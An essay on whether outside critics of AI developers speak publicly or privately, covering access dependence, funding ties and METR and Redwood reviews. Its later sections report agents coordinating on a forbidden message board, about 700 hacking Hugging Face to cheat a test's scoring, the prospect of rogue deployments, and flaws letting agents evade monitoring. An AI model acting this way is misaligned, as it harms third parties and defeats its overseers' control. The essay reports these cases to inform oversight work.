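# Whether outside critics of AI developers speak publicly or privately, and what difference it makes

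## Who the critics are and what choosing a channel involves

External critics of AI developers are people and organisations who object from outside to how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build, test or release advanced AI models. They can publish their objections in a report, an open letter, an interview or a court filing (public criticism), or raise them only with the company, in a meeting or a confidential report (private engagement). Some do both, one after the other.

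A good deal of outside safety work needs the developer's models, internal records or offices. Access dependence is a critic's reliance on models, data, staff or premises that the developer can withdraw. It gives a critic a reason to keep an objection quiet, whether or not doing so is effective.

### The critics and what they depend on

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety practices. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Donations fund METR's work, so developers have little control over its budget, but it relies on them for access to the models it studies and for tokens, the units in which they bill for model use.

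Most such work begins when a company opts in or commissions and pays for an evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company controls the terms either way. It cites reports of developers limiting what evaluators may see and leaving them very little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that most evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, is more positive, writing that outside assessments can, in appropriate contexts, build confidence in safety claims and supplement a company's own expertise.

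Embedded evaluators, a newer kind of critic, work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. An embedded evaluator sees far more than someone sending prompts from outside, and so has more access to lose.

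In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the infrastructure it runs on. They treat grant money as held by the evaluator, but a company's free credits as only partly held, because the provider can take them back. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises they studied, evaluators that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to continue testing without a provider's consent as part of independence. They also discuss researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access, even when nobody censors them.

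Not every evaluator is in that position. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Shlegeris told a reader who thought assessors had to give up either access or integrity that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat".

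Independent researchers have no agreement with the developer and work through ordinary accounts. The company can restrict those accounts, and many companies block requests that would expose a safety problem, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which draws on a review of seven companies' policies. Researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. The group could be very large, since *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, includes any user, journalist or well-meaning hacker who notices a flaw.

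Advocacy groups and the people who publish safety scorecards can work entirely from public documents, but this makes them less credible. Shlegeris recalls that the scorecard AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff trusted the scorecard less as a result. A company can always answer such critics by saying they know nothing about what happens inside it.

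Some of these groups receive money from the developers themselves. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations during 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Other ties are less direct. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times the total that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has ever granted. Anthropic's value has since risen a great deal, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's biggest funder, has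 said that his Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation", as Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported; Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. None of this reporting documents a group that softened its criticism for a donation, but a group with no developer among its donors may still benefit financially if one developer does well.

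Former employees often know more than any of these critics, and they no longer need access to the company's models or premises. But a confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's non-public information, and some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing secret. Many also own shares in the company. According to Transformer, Anthropic's former staff first got the chance to sell theirs in February 2026, when the company, then privately held, opened a sale of up to $6 billion. Before then, former employees' savings could depend on whether the company they wanted to criticise let them sell.

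### The range of channels

Channels range from private to public. The most private is a confidential conversation, which leaves no record that an outsider could find. A private report puts the objection in writing, and the choice of recipient matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between a senior employee responsible for safety, the board of directors and a government body. A report to government is hard to classify because the public learns nothing, but the developer no longer controls what happens next. Such a report is a protected disclosure if the law shields the person who makes it from retaliation.

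The next channel is publication with the developer's involvement, where the word "public" can mislead. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of openness about an assessment: nothing, a bare statement that it took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Before a report appears, the developer may ask for redactions, meaning the removal of material it considers sensitive. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control, which is the power to decide what the report concludes and what is published. They would let a developer remove trade secrets or security details, but never a finding that is merely unflattering. They also describe an exit clause that lets the developer block all the findings, leaving the evaluator free to publish only the purpose and dates of the review. A reader could easily mistake that notice for a sign that the review found no problems.

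Even an unblocked report can require a lot of trust from readers. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for a report whose conclusion rests on facts it does not state. Readers learn that things look fine but cannot check why.

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. The critic tells the company about a flaw in private, then publishes without asking its permission once the company has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. HackerOne, which sells vulnerability-disclosure services and so has an interest in the matter, has backed a "default to disclosure" rule for AI flaws that follows the same pattern.

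The most public channels are the open letter, the public resignation and the lawsuit. An open letter spreads the risk over many signatories. A resignation draws attention because the person gives up a job, but nobody can do it twice at the same firm. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, though a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not release in response to a letter. A critic can still publish a complaint after private talks fail, but cannot make it confidential again afterward.

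### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for choices like these comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* examines what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they rely on gets worse. They can exit, by buying elsewhere, resigning or moving away, or they can use voice, which means complaining in the hope of improvement. Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and complain when they could leave. Hirschman thought that people tend to complain less when they can easily leave. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, the officials who run the public schools may welcome the drop in complaints instead of improving the schools.

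Hirschman's concept of voice ranged from petitioning management to stirring up public opinion. Private engagement and public criticism are therefore both forms of voice, and his three-part scheme does not distinguish between them. The scheme is also hard to apply to critics who are neither members nor customers. In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman described exit and voice as reactions to organisations "to which one belongs or with which one does business", and a complainant who uses voice remains a member or customer.

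The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither. Someone who resigns publicly does both at once. Former employees no longer have labour to withhold, so any influence their criticism has must come from what they know and who listens.

An outside evaluator fits even less well. It can exit, in a sense, by declining the next assessment, but if assessments are voluntary the developer may hardly notice, while the evaluator loses access to the systems it exists to examine. The developer can also end the relationship, so the organisation being criticised holds most of the power to end it. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned Hirschman's ideas into a formal game in 2017 and concluded that citizens' complaints move a government only if the citizens could leave and the government needs them to stay.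 By the same reasoning, an evaluator's private complaint carries weight to the extent that the developer wants the evaluator's name attached to its safety claims. The opposing argument, which describes advocacy groups quite well, is that people who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise and get heard through numbers.

Loyalty may make outside evaluators less critical, whereas in Hirschman's account it leads members to stay and complain. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who grow close to a developer's staff, or hope for more work from it, will soften their findings.

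### A small decision model

A numerical example makes the role of access easier to see. Suppose a critic values one change by a developer at V = 10 and continued access to that developer at A = 6. A private approach succeeds with probability p = 0.2. Public criticism succeeds with probability q = 0.4, but ends the critic's access with probability r = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

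Criticizing only in private is worth pV = 0.2 × 10 = 2, while going public at once is worth qV − rA = 4 − 3 = 1. So the critic stays private, even though public criticism is twice as likely to work.

Going public is the better choice whenever A is below (q − p)V/r, which comes to 4. A critic with A = 2 gets 4 − 1 = 3 from going public and 2 from staying private. By Shlegeris's description, Redwood is closer to this case than an organisation whose whole programme needs the developers' cooperation.

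The critic could also go to the developer privately first and name a date for publication. If the developer believes the deadline, the chance of private success might rise to 0.35. The plan is then worth 0.35 × 10, plus a 0.65 chance of falling back on public criticism worth 1, for a total of 4.15. If the deadline had no effect and p stayed at 0.2, the plan would still be worth 2.8.

The threat to publish works only if the developer believes it. Once the private approach has failed, silence is worth nothing to the critic and publication is worth qV − rA, which is positive only while A is below 8. At A = 10 publication is worth −1, so the developer can work out that the critic will back down, and the deadline has no effect. A critic who depends heavily on the developer therefore loses the threat of publication as well as publication itself. Critics can prevent this by binding themselves beforehand,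 for instance with a contract that guarantees the right to publish and a standing policy of using it. If that brings p back up to 0.35, the critic with A = 10 can expect 3.5 − 0.65 = 2.85, which is better than the 2 from private talks alone.

| Value of access | Private only | Public only | Private, then public at a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 2 | 3 | 5.45 |
| A = 6 | 2 | 1 | 4.15 |
| A = 10 | 2 | −1 | 2.85 if bound in advance, otherwise 2 |

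The last column does so well partly because this model assumes that waiting doesn't reduce a complaint's value. But a complaint about an AI model due for release in two weeks may be worthless in three. If half of V is lost by the deadline, then with A = 6 publication is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the threat to publish is again not credible.

The model also leaves out everyone except the critic and the developer. A published finding informs regulators, customers and the public whether or not the company changes anything. If that benefit is worth more than 1 and A = 6, going public at once beats staying private. But access also has public value, since an evaluator who keeps it may find the next problem.

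The value of r is not fixed either. A law that gave evaluators a right to access would push it towards zero. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. But under the statute the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who offends the developer could still lose the next year's contract.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

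Real values for p and q would be more useful than the invented ones, but the first obstacle to finding them is that private successes are seldom visible. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation sorts information, including its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all done under a non-disclosure agreement, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. If a remark in a meeting during that work had led a company to fix something, the public record would look the same as it does now.

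Silence is just as hard to interpret, because an evaluator that publishes no complaint may have found nothing wrong, settled the matter privately, or kept quiet for fear of losing access.

Developers rarely say what caused a change. Crediting a critic invites more criticism, and by the time a developer acts, its own staff, its customers and several regulators may have been asking for the same thing. When a change follows a public campaign, the developer may already have been working on it.

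The hardest problem is selection. Critics choose the channel they expect to work, and developers choose which reviews to allow. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects a good result. In another example with invented numbers, critics have 100 complaints. In 40 of them, the company would give way to anyone who asked. In the other 60, a private request never works and public criticism works a quarter of the time. If every critic starts in private and goes public only after a refusal, private engagement succeeds in 40 cases out of 100 and public criticism in 15 out of 60. Private engagement looks much more effective, at 40% against 25%, yet if all 100 critics had gone public at the start, 55 would have succeeded. Unreported private successes have the opposite effect, making private engagement look less effective than it is.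 Nobody knows the size of either error.

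## The case for speaking out and the case for cooperating

Without good measurements, critics have had to argue from theory and experience about whether to speak publicly or privately. Much of that argument has taken place inside the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, advocates and donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. For years they mostly followed what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game" approach, taking jobs at developers, advising governments and lobbying for caution at think tanks.

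That consensus has broken down, even over Anthropic, the developer the community trusted most. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had tried to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, and to make companies compete on safety.

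### Arguments for speaking out

Criticism of a developer is a public good. Many people benefit from it, but only the critic risks losing a possible job, an invitation or a friendly contact. People will therefore criticize developers too little, even if no company threatens anyone.

This argument supports slightly less than its advocates want. Accurate praise is also a public good, and a community that gave people status simply for criticising would get plenty of careless criticism. So the community should reward accurate assessments, whether favourable or critical, though favourable ones need less support because developers will gladly publicise them.

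Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński (2025) made a related case in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. They argued that a developer's employees should state their views publicly if they joined to make AI safer, thought the current race unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction, and would prefer a ban on building human-level AI. They added that these employees could protect some of their influence by not calling the present course insane. Whether employees speak up also matters for outside critics, because a company can dismiss outsiders more easily when the insiders who agree with them stay quiet.

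The comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* include a frank exchange between Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Nanda thought a public statement would either go unnoticed and do nothing, or get noticed and annoy people inside the company. Senior figures might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and then be harder to persuade on particular decisions. Nanda preferred internal memos and company-wide chat channels. Nanda also thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and pointed out that someone who stays silent may simply disagree.

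Soares answered that policymakers look to the companies' researchers to learn whether the danger is real, and that the researchers' silence misleads them. Several elected officials had reacted to that silence in conversations with Soares. Soares also argued that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda doubted that more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would ever sign up, or that they would add much when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, was already saying similar things.

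Soares and Nanda also disagreed about what a company's reaction would reveal. If a developer stopped researchers from giving interviews because they had called the race dangerous, Soares would conclude that persuasion from inside was unlikely to work either. Nanda thought this was reading too much into it. Large companies are bureaucracies, Nanda argued, and the people who guard the company's image are mostly not the people who choose its safety techniques, so a strict media policy is little evidence of how the rest of the company behaves. I find this description of companies plausible, but viewers who assume that a developer's researcher is speaking freely on a podcast may still draw the wrong conclusions, a drawback Nanda openly accepted.

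Another commenter, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, had moved from Nanda's position to Soares's. This person thought most people worry about bad publicity because they see others worrying about it, so quiet influence leaves the taboo in place and may strengthen it. They cited Washington, where a sudden change in opinion after ChatGPT's release overtook years of insider work. Someone in the same thread pointed out that ChatGPT was a product anyone could try, so its effect doesn't show that a few outspoken people can change minds. A policy shift caused by the open letters of 2023 would be better evidence, but the person who suggested this did not know how large the letters' effect had been.

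Private talks also leave no public record, so if two evaluators raised the same worry with a company a year apart, the second would never learn what the company had promised the first. But outsiders who debate a company's plans in public often don't know what those plans are, so their advice may be useless, and staff who have read several bad versions of an argument are less likely to listen to a good one. Sending the company a private memo and publishing it some months later would partly avoid both problems.

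The broadest complaint about insider work is that it left the public out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes years of discussion behind closed doors, partly because of a concern, reasonable at the time, that publicity might set off a race. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* did help motivate the founding of OpenAI. But industry lobbyists and populist politicians have since moved into the public debate that the AI safety community stayed out of. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised constituencies will shape the result.

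Transformer credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. These reversals show that insider victories are fragile, though nobody knows whether a popular movement would have won anything that lasted longer.

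The commentator Anton Leicht thinks it would have done worse. Leicht expects a mass movement to drop extinction risk in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, and to use up the credibility that experts now have. The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it hired John Sherman to run public engagement. It parted with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which Sherman called burning down the labs a "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman later expressed regret for the wording. Leicht's objection is a good one against some kinds of campaigning, but it hardly applies to an evaluator who publishes a careful and unwelcome report.

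### Arguments for cooperating

In May 2023 Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked on extinction risk for about a decade, argued that people were criticising OpenAI too much. OpenAI was an easy target because it had released products widely and spoken openly about its plans. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) warns that heavily criticising the most forthright company teaches every other company to be less forthright. Critch gave the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta. By Critch's account, safety advocates were very rude to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, and LeCun's public statements about AI risk later became much worse. Critch partly blamed the advocates, and feared that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would react the same way.

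One man's changing opinions are weak evidence, especially when the person judging them disagrees with his final view. Critch's advice was to choose targets and words more carefully, not to avoid public criticism altogether. In the same post, Critch called for a ban on Microsoft deploying AI models at scale, and he had signed that year's open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments.

A similar worry arose when campaigners bought advertisements that quoted AI leaders on how badly things could go. Executives might stop speaking candidly if their words are used against them. On this view, critics and companies are in a repeated game, so critics should cooperate while companies behave well and retaliate only when they stop. The campaigners' defenders replied that companies building systems they consider potentially lethal had already stopped behaving well, and that the public is entitled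 to know what those companies believe.

The predicted silence has not happened so far, at least at Anthropic. Nolan noted that the company warned investors in its 2026 prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what its executives would say voluntarily.

Another argument for restraint is that society resists groups that seem to want power. Raising large sums, placing allies in government and steering companies all look like a bid for control, whatever the motive. Yet much of this is private influence. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this point in a survey of 17 safety experts that Transformer discusses, criticising the field's emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. Cooperation in this sense means explaining oneself to the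 public and building institutions that others can trust, which a critic could do while remaining quite distant from the developers.

The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI also weakened the case for relying on inside influence. The board, which included people worried about safety, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Some advocates concluded that years of friendliness had achieved very little, and that companies would take them seriously only if they could also apply pressure. Others concluded instead that people who had just lost to an experienced political operator should not pick another fight with him.

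In a few cases, one can see how a developer responded to criticism. Altman sent Soares a draft of a 2023 post on OpenAI's plans. *Comments on OpenAI's planning for AGI and beyond* records Soares's objections; some of the wording changed before publication, but the main disagreements remained. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin publicly criticised Anthropic over its leaked draft of a federal AI bill and much else, including its spending on computing power and its weakened safety commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised Amodei for engaging with the substance of the criticism. A long reply is not a change of policy, but it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic stops listening to anyone who criticises it in public.

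### Careers and friendships

The best evidence of pressure on careers comes from inside the companies. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers for unflattering implications, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper cleared sometimes didn't start the project. The former employee asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional retaliation.

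Nanda gave a milder account of how large companies handle interviews, based on a general model of big firms rather than a specific case. Staff who embarrass the company would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and would risk dismissal only if they kept giving interviews after being told to stop. The communications department also often demands the right to edit a podcast before it appears. The former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher in the same discussion remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, though often no concrete threat seemed worth fearing in hindsight. For a time this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI but was still afraid of being fired.

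Firings have happened, but their causes are hard to establish. In a prominent example, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and the detailed account Zvi relayed in *OpenAI #8* was Aschenbrenner's own.

The evidence is thinner for outside critics. Many people who enter AI safety hope to work at a developer one day, for the salary, the prestige or the chance to influence the most important systems. Many also believe that a reputation for criticism would keep them from being hired. This belief is enough to keep people quiet even if it is false. None of the accounts above identifies an applicant whom a developer rejected for past criticism, but such an applicant would seldom learn the reason.

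Some evidence points the other way. Several employees of AI companies used the comments on Ishual and Bagiński's post to support a slowdown or a ban. One who worked at Anthropic said that expressing such views internally brought little social penalty there, but doubted that this was true elsewhere. An OpenAI employee opposed a ban but defended a colleague's freedom to speak. However, people were less likely to comment the more they had to fear from doing so.

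Friendships are much better documented than their effects. Transformer suggests that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a developer. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Ngo thinks it very plausible that the rest of the movement will mainly end up as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic.

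None of this is a documented case of someone dropping a criticism to spare a friend, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handled these tensions in good faith. Friends in the same small field may also agree because they have read the same things and reached the same conclusions. That would still be a problem for readers who want an independent opinion, because an evaluator who shares a developer's assumptions may miss the same problems without feeling any pressure.

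### Money that depends on developers' shares

Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research through a $36 million grant. Stan explained in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that Redwood was one of two organisations OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Stan worries that independent scrutiny will then rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinised. Even if no donor interferes, a fall in AI shares, perhaps after a serious accident, could cut the budgets of the people best able to investigate the accident.

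Most of the expected money hasn't been donated yet. The pledge by Anthropic's founders was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL.com's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Large staff donations that haven't arrived can hardly have changed grantees' behaviour, although the hope of receiving them might have.

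Anthropic's own safety policy, revised in February 2026, requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Recipients have very different rules on such gifts. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. That wording would allow gifts from other employees, though METR said its practice was generally much stricter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from developers' staff.

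Developers can also pay advocacy groups directly. Anthropic (2026) restricted its $40 million for Public First Action to public education and policy work, and ruled out spending on elections. Even with those limits, the group has a reason to avoid offending a donor of that size.

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has said that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. This accusation goes further than the evidence, since a refusal would be just as consistent with the funder thinking a pause campaign is unwise. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the funder's internal reasoning or comparing how it treats equally strong groups that don't threaten Anthropic.

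The second accusation came from the writer Kevin Bass, who claimed in a September 2026 post that METR's favourable reviews of Anthropic ultimately depend on Dustin Moskovitz's shares in the company. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos, which reported the claim without checking it, found that the latest tax filing of Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures does not list Anthropic by name. METR's conflict policy states that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company. Even if Bass traced the money correctly, he would have shown a shared financial interest but not that METR changed a finding.

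*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay, offers a more careful version of the concern. It describes capture as losing the ability to produce findings that threaten a funder, even if nobody currently wants to produce any. This can happen without instructions from donors, because Anthropic's employees will tend to support groups whose work they find sensible, and groups that want to slow Anthropic down will grow more slowly. The essay raises this as a question to investigate and does not claim that capture has already happened. It also names possible safeguards, such as government funding and foundations with no ties to the industry.

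Unusually for this debate, the essay makes predictions: within five years, wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on developers will grow more slowly than average. It also predicts that METR's budget will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from government or other sources outside the industry. The author will concede being wrong if non-industry sources provide over half the money and the groups' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic.

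The first prediction would be a useful measure of dependence, although the author had no current baseline for it. The METR prediction is harder to interpret. An evaluator that refuses donations from developers' staff will grow more slowly as a result, so a small budget could as easily be a sign of independence as of punishment. METR was also not short of money in 2026, and Protos reported $71 million in new commitments over six months. A better test would compare what evaluators concluded about the same developer before and after their funding changed. Evaluators would need to publish their donors and findings in enough detail to make that comparison possible.

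## METR and Redwood Research: reports written with the companies' permission

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to get information or publish its findings. METR released three reviews with such permission in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research. The terms gave METR more than it had when it first tried out its methods on GPT-4 and Claude. At that time it had no formal arrangements with the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision about releasing a model. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of those models as audited.

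### The three reviews

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

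METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, examines the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat.

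The third review covered the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined it between 21 July and 11 August, and the two groups published a summary on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This work overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, so METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation for two projects at once.

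### Who decided what to examine

OpenAI set the period for the Hugging Face investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in a post the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a sensible question, but also the one most likely to direct attention to somebody other than OpenAI. The investigators' answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

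Several harder questions were out of scope: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the agreement covered neither matter. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was glad that OpenAI had allowed the work, but wanted to know why nobody outside the company was investigating the rest.

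METR had described a much more ambitious investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The researchers would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

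In the Hugging Face case, METR received transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and barred its own researchers from using it too. METR had written in July that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and that fairly describes what it then produced.

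At first OpenAI offered the investigators only two days on its premises. They worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They raised questions about the data in a private report, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In a second private report, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again, this time with 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

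The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the extra data showed them that it was a name, usually of an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments. They could also now check how complete their evidence was. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

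Outsiders can follow this private complaint from start to finish, which is rare. The investigators objected to the data, OpenAI supplied better data, and the published report describes both steps. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models tenfold between the first visit and the last.

But six days were still far too few for three people to read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one instance it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR wrote that it had noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. Some LessWrong readers asked whether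 OpenAI would have allowed the investigators to use another company's model, which the published report had left unclear.

### What the companies could stop or remove

The three agreements gave the companies different powers over the published text.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private version | One report for each company | Earlier drafts, with over 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning | 61 pages |
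| Public version | Full report on the industry | Full report, with at most 30 verbatim excerpts | Broad summary |
| Could a company remove non-public information? | Yes | Yes, except the general scope and terms | Yes, if sensitive |
| Could the evaluators disclose important redactions without the company's consent? | Yes | Yes, in a general statement | No |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report, but none had a right to approve the text. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and made minor edits after hearing from them. METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

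The companies still had a lot of control over the evidence. METR could reach any conclusion it liked, but could not publicly support it with facts that a company wanted to keep secret. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it described as subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to the reader.

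Each company could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and left, readers would have seen the same four names. Most of METR's staff might not have known either, because METR shares information about unreleased models, including who developed them, only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe is less generous to developers, because it lets the public learn that a review took place.

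Companies are easier to recruit if they can withdraw without public notice. A cautious legal department may keep its company out of a pilot if leaving would produce a headline, and METR did get four large competitors to take part. But the companies that complete a review may be those with the least embarrassing results, so its conclusions may not apply to other developers.

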